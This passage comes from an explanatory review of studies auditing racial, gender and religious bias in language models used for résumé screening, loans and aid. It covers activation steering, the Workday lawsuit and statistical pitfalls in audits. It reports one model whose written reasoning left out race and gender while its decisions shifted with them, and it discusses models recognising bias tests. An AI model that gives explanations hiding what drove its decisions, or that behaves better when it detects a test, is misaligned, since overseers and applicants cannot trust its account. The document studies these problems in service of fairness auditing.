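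Leaving names off résumés doesn't necessarily isolate the effect of religion. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) used anonymous Singaporean résumés with details such as volunteering for crowd control at a mosque or at a procession for Thaipusam, a Hindu festival. The mosque volunteer also speaks Malay and practises silat, a Southeast Asian martial art, while the Thaipusam volunteer speaks Tamil. These combinations are realistic because religion, language and ethnicity overlap heavily in Singapore. But if a model scored the two résumés differently, the comparison could not separate the effect of religion from the effects of language and ethnicity.

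Stating the religion removes most of that ambiguity, but applicants seldom mention their faith. Under guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, quoted in *HireWatch* (2026), most employers should not ask about an applicant's place or days of worship. A sentence such as "the applicant is Muslim" is as conspicuous in a job or loan application as the mentions of pregnancy in Veldanda and colleagues' résumés. The model may also detect that it is being tested for discrimination and answer more carefully than it would in ordinary use.

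Comparing two stated religions solves part of this problem, since both versions are equally odd. But to test whether the model penalises any mention of religion, the auditor also needs a version with an equally irrelevant secular detail. A better design might keep the name, nationality and languages fixed and change only where the applicant volunteers, for example at a mosque, gurdwara, church or secular charity. The volunteer work should be the same in each version, because organising a festival and teaching a weekend class may suggest different skills.

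### From a violent story to a loan decision

GPT-3's completions are good evidence that it had learned to associate Muslims with violence, but they don't establish that it would have rejected a Muslim loan applicant. The prompt gave the model almost no information except the word "Muslims", whereas a loan application contains income, debts and a credit history. Whether someone will repay a loan also has little to do with whether they are violent.

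The limited evidence suggests that violent completions about a religious group don't always predict how a model treats applicants from that group. When Arcuschin and colleagues used religious categories from the debate studies in a loan task, GPT-3.5 approved applicants described as Muslim more often than those described as Jewish (by 5.7 points) or Buddhist (by 4.2). Hemmatian and colleagues had found a strong association between Muslims and violence in ChatGPT, which at first ran on a version of GPT-3.5. These results are a reason not to infer the direction of a model's loan decisions from the violent stories it writes, though they don't prove that one model had both tendencies, because the versions may differ.

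An association with violence could matter more when a decision turns on whether someone seems dangerous, as in hiring a security guard or assessing an asylum claim. It would also matter if a model first summarised an applicant's file in a way that made them sound threatening. Auditors would have to test those tasks directly. A pipeline's results on loan decisions neither replicate nor contradict the findings of Abid and colleagues, whether or not they show a penalty for Muslims.

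## Realistic job details and indirect signs of identity

Most of the audits described so far gave models little information about the employer. In practice, an employer would probably describe the company and tell the model how selective to be. Karvonen and Marks found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) that such details can produce a racial or gender gap in a model that had seemed almost neutral, and that the gaps favoured Black and female applicants. Arcuschin and colleagues later tested their pipeline on the same résumés and took most of their reference findings from Karvonen and Marks.

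### Company descriptions and selective hiring

Karvonen and Marks took 120 information-technology résumés from the set Veldanda and colleagues used, and in most runs left out nine very long ones. They made four versions of each, for a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman, by changing the name, email address and pronouns. This gave about 220 matched pairs for race and the same number for gender. The model acted as a screening agent and answered yes or no on whether to interview the applicant.

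Every request also contained one of four instructions against bias:

- a reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal
- a warning from Tamkin and colleagues' study, which rules out favouring disadvantaged groups as well as penalising them
- advice to check the assessment for hidden assumptions and unnecessary requirements
- a three-paragraph statement on fairness, which says that favouring any group replaces one bias with another

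In the simple setting, the prompt contained little beyond this and the résumé. In the realistic setting, it also included the name of a company (Meta, General Motors or Palantir) and text from the company's careers page, usually several hundred words about its values. Some prompts added that the job attracts more than 200 applicants for ten interviews, and that the model should accept only applicants in roughly the top 10%.

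The table compares the simple setting with the one that used Meta's text. The gaps are in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions.

| Model | Accepted: simple, Meta | Race, simple: favours | Race, Meta: favours | Gender, simple: favours | Gender, Meta: favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87%, 40% | Black, 1.9 | Black, 11.6 | men, 0.3 | women, 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86%, 54% | White, 0.7 | Black, 10.3 | women, 0.9 | women, 2.6 |
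| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84%, 68% | Black, 1.1 | Black, 8.9 | women, 1.1 | women, 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80%, 49% | Black, 0.5 | Black, 8.4 | women, 0.7 | women, 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75%, 59% | Black, 1.1 | Black, 6.6 | women, 3.8 | women, 6.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93%, 83% | Black, 0.5 | Black, 3.8 | women, 0.2 | women, 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95%, 80% | Black, 0.5 | Black, 2.1 | women, 0.2 | women, 0.3 |

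Karvonen and Marks report gaps of up to 12 points. The gap could be larger with a single instruction, reaching 14.9 points for Mistral with the advice about hidden assumptions.

Karvonen and Marks describe the gaps in the simple setting as minimal. That is true for race, but GPT-4o already favoured women by 3.8 points. The sample is also too small to detect slight preferences. If the two résumés get different decisions in 3% of 222 pairs, a test with one instruction would reliably detect only gaps of about 3.3 points or more, and the largest racial gap Gao and colleagues found in any model was 3.0 points. Averaging over four instructions helps, but less than the published error bars suggest, because they were calculated as if the four runs were independent when all four used the same résumés.

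### Why context might widen the gaps

Meta's text also made the models much more selective. Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40%, and it developed the largest racial gap. The two models that still accepted at least 80% of applicants had the smallest gaps. Names tend to matter most in close decisions, as with the acceptance emails, and a model that accepts nearly everyone makes few close decisions. Part of the effect may therefore come from stricter screening rather than the company's values.

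The results with written reasoning fit this explanation. Karvonen and Marks had GPT-4o and Gemini write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, still using Meta's text. GPT-4o then accepted 80% of applicants and Gemini 87%. Gemini's racial gap almost vanished and GPT-4o's fell to 3.8 points. Adding the "top 10%" rule cut acceptance to 20% for GPT-4o and 47% for Gemini, and the racial gaps grew to 4.6 and 7.4 points. Under that rule, GPT-4o accepted 24% of the women and 16% of the men with the same résumés. The acceptance rate partly predicts these changes, though Karvonen and Marks regard them as unpredictable.

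Acceptance rates can't explain all of the difference in bias. With the advice about hidden assumptions, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 82% of applicants in the Meta setting and favoured Black applicants by 7.5 points. In the simple setting, it accepted about the same share under other instructions, but the gaps were 1.4 points or less.

Another possibility is that the models were responding to language about diversity, such as "people from all backgrounds" on Meta's page. Karvonen and Marks deleted the closing section on accessibility and engagement and reran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models still favoured Black and female applicants by about as much as before. The shortened text kept a few phrases such as "Serve everyone", but these seem too vague to cause gaps of this size.

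The instructions are harder to rule out as an explanation. Karvonen and Marks suspected that diversity language might interact with the warnings against discrimination, but removed only the diversity language. All four instructions mention race and gender and may have led some models to compensate, as the one-sentence fairness instruction apparently did in Gerszberg and colleagues' hiring test. A run without any of them would help settle this.

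The realistic setting is only somewhat realistic because it includes a long description of the employer but usually little about the duties of the job. Given a detailed list of requirements, a model might rely more on the applicant's skills and less on the name, or it might become even more selective.

### Explanations that omit race and gender

An employer may not catch such a bias by reading the model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for keywords in the settings where the gaps were significant, and also had GPT-4o review it. Neither method found any explanation that mentioned race or gender as a factor.

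They then examined Claude Sonnet 4, which its developer had trained to reason at length before answering. Under the original "top 10%" rule it rejected almost everyone, so they relaxed the rule to 20 interviews for 200 applicants. Claude then accepted 39%, and its acceptance rates for Black and female applicants were 10 to 11 percentage points higher than for White and male ones. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the applicant's apparent identity, but the reasoning contained no acknowledgment of race or gender.

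One of these résumés describes an engineer with about 20 years of mostly military experience. Claude accepted the version with the name Tamika Williams, saying that the technical and leadership skills would transfer to a private company. It rejected the version with the name Todd Baker and gave his lack of experience at a modern technology company as one reason. Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself, so a reader would notice the inconsistency only by comparing them.

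Some of the 63 changes may be due to chance. The study doesn't report how often Claude changed its answer when given an identical résumé twice. In chance cases, the explanation would have no influence of race or gender to mention. But chance alone would not favour one group by 10 points, so at least some explanations left out something that affected the decision.

### Moving the model's activations to a midpoint

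A matched pair alone can't show whether a model responded to race or to a name's rarity or class associations. Karvonen and Marks looked for evidence inside four open models, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect and alter.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents every word or part of a word as a list of numbers, called an activation, which works like the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that some concepts correspond to directions in this space, so two texts that differ in such a concept tend to have activations at different positions along its direction.

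To find the directions for race and gender, Karvonen and Marks used Tamkin and colleagues' short written cases. At each layer they followed these steps:

1. Average the activations for cases about one group, such as White people, and do the same for the other group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its usual variation, then scale the whole list to a length of 1. The result is the direction, *u*.
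3. Measure how far along *u* each group's average lies, and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation *v* to that midpoint.

The last step uses the formula

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*,

where *v* · *u* is the activation's position along the direction. Suppose the average for White people is at 3 and the average for Black people at 1, so *b* is 2. An activation at 2.8 moves back by 0.8, and one at 1.3 moves forward by 0.7. Both end up at 2, and nothing else about them changes. Karvonen and Marks made this correction for race and gender together, at every word and layer. They had first tried a simpler method that removes the direction altogether, but it left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

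These are the results with Meta's text, again averaged over the four instructions. The last column gives the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

| Model | Race: before, after | Gender: before, after | Accepted: before, after | MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | Black 11.6, White 0.6 | women 6.8, women 2.4 | 40%, 33% | −0.1 |
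| Gemma 3 12B | Black 10.3, Black 0.2 | women 2.6, women 0.7 | 54%, 67% | −3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Black 3.8, Black 0.5 | women 2.0, women 1.1 | 83%, 87% | −1.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Black 2.1, White 0.5 | women 0.3, men 0.5 | 80%, 79% | −0.5 |

After the correction, every average gap fell below 2.5 points. The correction also worked when Karvonen and Marks combined General Motors' text with the "top 10%" rule. However, some of the individual gaps behind these averages were larger. Gemma 3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another.

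The correction only slightly reduced general knowledge in three of the models, but its effect on acceptance rates is more worrying. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the removal of bias, but removing bias alone should leave the new rate between the old rates for the two groups. Gemma 3 12B accepted 48% of White applicants and 59% of Black applicants before the correction, and 67% of all applicants after it. Mistral accepted a slightly smaller share of applicants after the correction than it had from either group before. The correction must therefore have changed something else about how these two models judged résumés.

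This weakens the causal evidence a little. If the edit disturbs a model's judgement in general, it might shrink the gap for reasons unrelated to race or gender. Editing an unrelated direction by the same amount would test this, but Karvonen and Marks don't report doing so. Even so, when they applied directions found in short invented cases to real résumés, the gaps nearly disappeared in every model that had sizeable gaps. The most likely explanation is that these models represent race and gender internally and use them in the decision.

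An employer can apply the method only to a model whose activations it can change. For Claude, GPT-4o or Gemini, only the developer could do so.

### Colleges on anonymous résumés

Removing names doesn't remove every sign of race. Karvonen and Marks took the names off the résumés and added one line saying the applicant was active in a college's alumni technology network. For Black applicants the college was Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black. For White applicants it was Georgetown or Emory, which are in the same cities and have broadly similar academic standing.

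With Meta's text, all four open models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. The average gaps were 7.6 points for Mistral and Gemma 3 12B, 2.6 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.3 for Gemma 2 27B. These gaps were smaller than those from names in three models and about the same in Gemma 2.

A college can indicate more than race, since employers may associate each of these four with a reputation or set of subjects, and Morehouse is a men's college. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that comparing résumés can't separate race from these differences, so they applied the same correction as before. The gaps fell to between 0.3 and 2.1 points, though Gemma 3 12B now favoured the mostly White colleges. Because the directions came from cases that never mentioned these colleges, the smaller gaps are good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college.

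It also supports the finding about names. A name and a college could each affect a decision for several reasons, but race is the most obvious thing they have in common.

### Languages, activities and hobbies

*Small Changes, Big Impact* tested a wider range of cues in anonymous résumés and found a different preference. It collected 100 Singaporean job advertisements and used a model to write one suitable résumé for each. It then added a section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and a gender. Each résumé had five versions for each of the eight combinations, plus the original, which gave 18 models 4,100 résumés to judge.

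Every model tested could infer ethnicity and gender from this section alone, with F1 scores of at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender. To see which cues mattered, the researchers removed them one type at a time for Gemini 3 Flash. Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity but not gender, for which the score was 0.47 with languages only, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering added as well, and 0.98 once hobbies were included.

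In one test, a model chose between the original résumé and a version with the extra section, presented in both orders. In the other, it scored each résumé separately from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. Chinese men ranked highest in both tests. Indian applicants did worst in the direct comparisons, and Malay women did worst in the scoring. On average, the best and worst groups were 6 to 7 percentage points apart.

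Men also ranked above women within every ethnic group in the scoring test, while most recent audits that changed only names found a preference for women. The cues may explain the difference, since the male versions included a robotics club and building computers, and the female ones included baking. A robotics club suggests some technical ability, so a higher score might reflect that skill as well as gender. Keita and colleagues' résumés had a similar problem, because the masculine descriptions in them raised salary estimates regardless of the name.

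The researchers argue that relevance to the job is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the groups ranked similarly in occupations dominated by men, by women and by neither. They also tested four models on résumés that differed only in the languages listed, and all four most often chose the version associated with Chinese applicants. This test isolates the effect of the listed languages well, but Mandarin could be useful even in a job that doesn't require it, because about three-quarters of the country's residents are Chinese. The result is therefore convincing evidence that the languages affect the decision, but weaker evidence that ethnicity does.

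In the direct comparisons, the average win rate also differed by about 10 points from the 50% expected of a neutral model. So whether a résumé had the extra section mattered more than which group the section suggested.

Asking models for a short explanation before the decision slightly widened the average difference between groups, though the difference shrank in some models and grew in others.

### Dialect

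A person's way of writing can also indicate race. In 2024, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues published *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* in *Nature*. They gave models short texts in African American English and in Standard American English and asked for judgements about the writers. The models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, the models were also more likely to convict these speakers and to sentence them to death.

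This is the opposite of the racial preference that Karvonen and Marks found with names and colleges. Developers may have trained models to be careful about explicit mentions of race without affecting how they respond to dialect. But the tasks were also very different. A short text gives almost no information about someone's qualifications, so the job question is closer to Bai and colleagues' association tests than to résumé screening. Résumés rarely contain much dialect, so the finding matters more for cover letters, recorded interviews and chat-based screening, where an auditor could change the dialect of an answer without changing its content.

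### What is known about tools in use

All of these experiments used invented decisions. The best-known challenge to a tool that employers use is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that use Workday's software, some of them rejected within hours. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that, according to the plaintiffs, Morehouse College on his résumé could have indicated his race.

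The tools mostly rank or label applicants. The court's May 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* describes one called Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims to proceed against Workday, including one that the software uses gaps in employment history as an indirect sign of disability (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only qualifications.

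The plaintiffs asked the court in September 2026 to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. The company says each employer configures the tools and makes its own decisions, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined the age claim. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The court has not ruled on these arguments, and the hearing is on March 9, 2027.

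Even if the plaintiffs win, the case may not produce evidence comparable to the audits. The judge rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but let the plaintiffs pursue a disparate impact claim, which requires showing that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Plaintiffs usually show this by comparing outcomes for real applicants, who differ in more than race. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. A matched-pair result would require running the same application through the same employer's settings twice, changing only an identity cue.

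The bias audits that employers publish under New York City's Local Law 144 also compare outcomes for different applicants, and they may miss real disparities. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) points out that the city's guidance lets a vendor combine data from several employers, and that the guidance's example calculation appears to merge different positions.

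Bommasani and colleagues show that an average across jobs can hide disparities in particular jobs. They studied 4.2 million real applications screened by pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. Across all positions, its models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US guidelines treat a statistically significant difference as a sign of adverse impact when the ratio is below 0.8. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of the positions they could test had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. In Stanford HAI's example, a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs can look neutral on average.

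The law's reach is also uncertain. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but Bommasani and colleagues cite research finding that employers have considerable discretion over whether the law applies to them. The published audits may therefore not represent the tools in use.

The pymetrics data are still the best evidence here on a deployed tool, and they come close to allowing a controlled experiment. The models always produce the same output for the same input, so Bommasani and colleagues could rerun about 940 applicants through 495 of them. But each input was a record of how an applicant had played the games, with no name, pronoun or college to change. Nobody knows how to make a matched pair of records that differ only in what race contributed to the play.

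## When the cue, the question or chance produces the result

Audits of the same model have reached opposite conclusions, as the résumé studies of GPT-3.5 did. Several studies from 2026 tested whether such disagreements come from the way researchers signal a group, word the question or handle random variation. Their results give good reason to doubt some small gaps found in earlier audits. But several of these studies could not have detected gaps that small, so their null results need as much scrutiny as positive results.

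### Different cues for the same group

Most audits use one kind of cue and treat the result as a finding about the group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is safe. They gave three models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2) requests for advice from users who wanted to know whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to ask for, or whether someone had treated them illegally. Each answer had to be yes, no or a number, and the user's race and gender should not have affected it. The researchers signalled race and gender in four ways:

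- a first name, supplied as something the model remembers about the user
- a label, such as "User is a Black male"
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group
- for race only, African American English in place of Standard American English

The researchers turned 501 requests into 14.8 million prompts by varying the wording, jobs and cities and adding the cues. For each request, they measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from its answer without a cue. They then checked whether different cues moved the same answers in the same way.

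Three different lists of names agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of about 0.99. Names and labels agreed fairly well (0.84), but dialect agreed poorly with both (0.49). The shifts were more similar when the same kind of cue signalled Black and White users (0.98) than when different kinds of cue signalled the same race (0.66). Much of a name's effect therefore came from there being a name at all, whichever race it suggested.

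The direction of the gap also depended on the cue. Across three models and three kinds of advice, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap, in eight of the nine combinations. The same was true of gender gaps in eight combinations. An auditor using only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

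These counts may overstate the problem. A single contradictory pair of cues counts as a reversal, and with samples this large, two gaps can be reliably different even when both are too small to matter. With names, most of the racial gaps were close to zero. The dialect comparison is also uneven, because Standard American English doesn't identify a user as White. Still, dialect differed from the majority in six of the nine combinations for race, so an audit based on names doesn't reliably show how a model treats people who write in African American English.

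One reason for the disagreement is that some cues barely signal race. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to classify each user as Black, White or unknown. GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 99% of users with a Black label, but for only 9 to 36% of those with a Black first name, depending on the list of names. It gave that answer for 10% of users when the cue was dialect and for less than 2% when the cue was earlier conversations. Gaebler and colleagues had found rates above 90% in most cases, but their applications contained more than a first name.

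If first names don't change a model's answers, that may mean only that the model did not infer the user's race. But a model can respond to a cue without making that inference. OLMo 2 never classified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. It may have been reacting to grammar or reading level. The result is the same for the user, but a fix aimed at the model's representation of race might not help.

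### Rating, ranking and dividing money

The form of the question could also explain why audits disagree. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested this with 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on GoFundMe appeals. Names indicated the claimants' race and gender. Fourteen models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests by priority, and divided $10,000 among several claimants.

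| Compared with White claimants | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Black claimants | 0.09 points higher | no effect found |
| Hispanic claimants | 0.06 points higher | 0.044 positions lower (not significant) |
| Asian claimants | 0.05 points higher | 0.067 positions lower |

Rating favoured all three minority groups, while ranking put Asian claimants behind White ones and may have done the same to Hispanic claimants. The reversal is statistically significant in both rating and ranking only for Asian claimants. Their ranking penalty is small, at 0.067 positions, which is equivalent to losing one place in about 15 rankings.

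Lukk argues that such differences in format can explain the contradictions between earlier audits. They may explain some, such as Nghiem and colleagues' finding that models picked women more often but offered them less. But Lukk's literature survey includes audits that rated one applicant at a time and still disagreed, such as those by Gaebler and colleagues and by Armstrong and colleagues, so something other than the choice between rating and ranking must explain that disagreement.

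When models divided money among claimants whose requests were identical except for the names, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. In a disguised version, Lukk gave the claimants different stories and paired each group with each story equally often. The typical model then split the money equally in only 2% of the sets that varied race and 28% of those that varied gender. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, and the average gender gap from $25 to $102.

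Lukk concludes that audits with identical applications understate bias. But the dollar figures probably exaggerate the difference, because they count a model's gap as positive whichever group received more. Random variation therefore raises the average, and it is much larger when the stories differ than when everyone gets the same amount. The claimants' stories also mattered much more than their names. People whose need had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than people whose own choices had caused their need.

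### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch more closely. They took 12 short profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage from *AgentFairBench*, a benchmark by Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026). Each profile appeared under 40 names from four racial groups and two genders. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the profiles from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked profiles in sets of four. Including various checks, the study made 40,726 requests.

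The researchers planned 36 comparisons. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian people with White people, and women with men, for each area and each type of question. None was significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings and is less strict than Bonferroni.

Their main test checked whether the gap between Black and White job applicants differed between rating and ranking. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. That interval includes a reversal as large as Lukk's, so the result can't rule one out.

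To find out what their data could rule out, Vohra and Ravikiran used equivalence tests. The researcher first chooses a margin, here the size of an effect that Lukk had published. The test concludes that the true gap is smaller than the margin only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within it. Black job applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher than White ones, with a standard error of 0.023. The upper end of the interval is therefore

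0.047 + 1.645 × 0.023 ≈ 0.085,

or 0.084 before rounding. This is just below Lukk's 0.090.

The first set of rankings was too small for a useful test, so the researchers added 600 more sets of hiring profiles after seeing the result. In the combined data, the gap was 0.008 positions, and the test excluded any gap larger than 0.052 positions. The table shows which gaps the results exclude for Black people compared with White people.

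| Effect to exclude | Hiring | Lending | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating gap of 0.090 points | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| Ranking gap of 0.067 positions | excluded | not excluded | not excluded |

In lending and triage, the design could reliably detect only ranking gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions.

Even the exclusions are narrower than they look. Vohra and Ravikiran took their ranking margin from Lukk's result for Asian claimants but applied it to Black applicants, for whom Lukk had found no ranking penalty, so they haven't excluded the penalty Lukk found for Asian claimants. The rating result doesn't rule out a smaller version of Lukk's effect. Black applicants got slightly higher ratings in four of the five models, and the pooled gap in lending, 0.045 points, was almost the same as in hiring. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that this could be a small, consistent preference.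 In an exploratory check, the gap shrank from 0.075 to 0.009 points when they reran two models with reasoning switched on.

They also planted biases of known size in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated planted gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, with intervals that included zero. This is good evidence that the analysis would detect a large bias, but the disputed effects are closer in size to the gaps it could not distinguish from chance.

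When Vohra and Ravikiran gave their five models Lukk's original aid requests, both gaps were in the same direction as Lukk's, but neither was significant. Another difference is that Lukk told models to put the requests in order, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. Some of the ranking penalty may appear only when a model has to separate people it would otherwise treat alike.

In *AgentFairBench*'s yes-or-no hiring test, the models shortlisted 56% of the profiles. The rate for Black names was 0.2 points lower than for White names (interval −0.5 to 0.2), a difference of about one decision in the 600 made for each racial group. The narrow interval means that names almost never changed the answers for these 12 profiles. This appears to conflict with Gao and colleagues' results, which showed gaps of a point or more in several models. However, fewer than half of the *AgentFairBench* hiring profiles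 are borderline cases, where a name has most room to matter, and a set with more of them could give a different result.

### A false finding from uneven matching

As a check, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the rating instruction and tested it on a sample of the hiring applications. One new wording briefly produced a large racial gap of 0.42 points, with applications averaging 3.01 under Black names and 3.43 under White names.

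The difference came from the schedule that assigned names to applications, not from the wording. The schedule had assigned Black names to the weaker applications more often, and the same two sets of applications already differed by 0.43 points with the original wording. After the researchers gave every application an equal number of names from each group, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for White names.

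Full matching prevents this mistake, but testing every combination of name and application takes many runs, so an auditor may test only some of them. The sample then has to be balanced within each application, because a group can have the right total number of applications and still have the worse ones.

### The advantage of being first

Listing a profile first raised it by 0.11 positions in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings. That is 0.094 standard deviations, about twice the largest demographic effect on the same rankings (0.049). The two effects are not statistically different, so we can't conclude that order matters more than race or gender. But an audit that always listed one group first could mistake an effect of order for an effect of race.

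The advantage of being listed first is much larger when a model has to choose between equally qualified candidates. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) gave six models pairs of people with the same qualifications, one identified as a member of a historically privileged group and the other as a member of a marginalised one. In hiring and housing, where the model had to select one person, all six models favoured whoever came first.

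Bhargava and colleagues scored these choices from −1, always the marginalised candidate, to 1, always the privileged one. They then reversed the order and separated the effect of position from that of identity. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in hiring, position was worth 0.80 and identity 0.11 in favour of the marginalised candidate. If the two effects simply add up, listing the privileged candidate first gives

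0.80 − 0.11 = 0.69,

which looks like a strong preference for privileged candidates. Listing that candidate second gives −0.80 − 0.11 = −0.91, an even stronger preference the other way. Only the average of the two orders, −0.11, reflects identity. All six models had a preference for the marginalised candidate once the researchers averaged over order.

Roy and colleagues likewise found that the order of two résumés significantly changed which one a model selected. Auditors can remove the problem by presenting every comparison in both orders, as Bone and colleagues did. It doesn't arise when the model sees one applicant at a time.

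### Whether models recognise the test

Models might answer more carefully when they recognise a bias test. To measure how often they recognise one, Vohra and Ravikiran opened a new session, showed the model a request it had already answered, and asked what the request was for. They used both a multiple-choice question and an open one. The table shows the share of answers that identified the request as a test of fairness or bias.

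| What the model had seen | Multiple choice | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| One profile under four names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| One profile four times, with names from one group and a different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Four different profiles, names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Four different profiles, names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The multiple-choice figures are unreliable for the sets of different profiles. Models picked the fairness option slightly more often when all the names came from one group and there was no racial or gender contrast to notice, so offering the option apparently suggested the answer. The open question is more informative. In their answers to it, models recognised sets of identical profiles but almost never the disguised ones.

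When the model had seen only one profile, none of its answers to the open question mentioned fairness or bias. Most résumé audits show one application at a time, so their results are unlikely to come from the model recognizing a test, at least where a name is the only cue and the prompt doesn't mention discrimination. Karvonen and Marks's prompts all warned against bias, which may have made the purpose of the test clearer. Even if a model identifies a test when asked afterwards, it may not have taken that into account in its decision.

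The same experiment casts doubt on one explanation for Lukk's equal splits. Lukk suggests that models split money equally because they detect a test about race or gender, and notes that they rarely split it equally when otherwise similar requests gave different causes for the need. But the cause of a need is a plausible reason to give someone more or less. A hobby is a better control because it is irrelevant to the decision. Vohra and Ravikiran's models gave equal ranks to every set that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, just as they did to every set that differed only in race. They may have done so simply because the applications didn't differ in any relevant way. However, the models also described the hobby sets as fairness tests, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

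### Comparing six groups with two runs

Morla and colleagues measured the noise floor by sending identical requests more than once. Claude Haiku returned the same score 35% of the time, Claude Sonnet 45%, and Claude Fable 56%. Llama 3.1 8B repeated its score 97% of the time with the temperature set to zero, so auditors need to measure the noise floor even at that setting.

They also need to compare equivalent measures. *AgentFairBench* gives each profile six names, one for each combination of three racial groups and two genders. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues divided the difference between the highest and lowest of the six scores by the average difference between two runs of an identical request. The ratio was about 2.4, which they interpreted as substantial bias.

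It was almost entirely an artefact. The more numbers someone draws from the same source, the further apart the highest and lowest tend to be. Suppose that names have no effect at all and that a model's scores vary randomly around 70 with a standard deviation of 4. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average differences are:

- between two runs: 1.128 × 4 = 4.5 points
- between the highest and lowest of six runs: 2.534 × 4 = 10.1 points

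Even with no bias, the ratio is 10.1 / 4.5, or about 2.25. The standard deviation cancels out, so a noisier or steadier model would give the same ratio. With ten groups, the ratio would be 2.73.

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. Imagine a weak applicant whom a model accepts at random 10% of the time, whatever the name. Two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. Six versions fail to agree unanimously with probability

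1 − 0.9⁶ − 0.1⁶ = 47%,

which is 2.6 times as often. An auditor who reported that changing the name altered the decision for 47% of such applicants, against a noise floor of 18%, would be reporting chance.

The fix is to compare the spread across six groups with the spread across six random answers to the same request. Morla and colleagues did this for 40 combinations of model, area and prompt style. Of these, 32 had a faulty ratio above 1, but only ten had a corrected ratio above 1. In those ten, the model's answers hardly varied between runs, so the corrected ratio divides by a number close to zero and isn't informative.

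Audits that compare two groups' average scores or acceptance rates avoid this error. The error matters more for results that pick out the best and worst of many groups, because chance alone would produce some gap between them. One such result is the gap of 6 to 7 points among eight groups in *Small Changes, Big Impact*.

### A small effect that survived

The size of the spread also doesn't show whether the same group keeps coming last. To test this, Morla and colleagues used a permutation test, shuffling the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and checking how often the group averages were as far apart as in the real data. If names have no effect, the real averages should be about as far apart as the shuffled ones.

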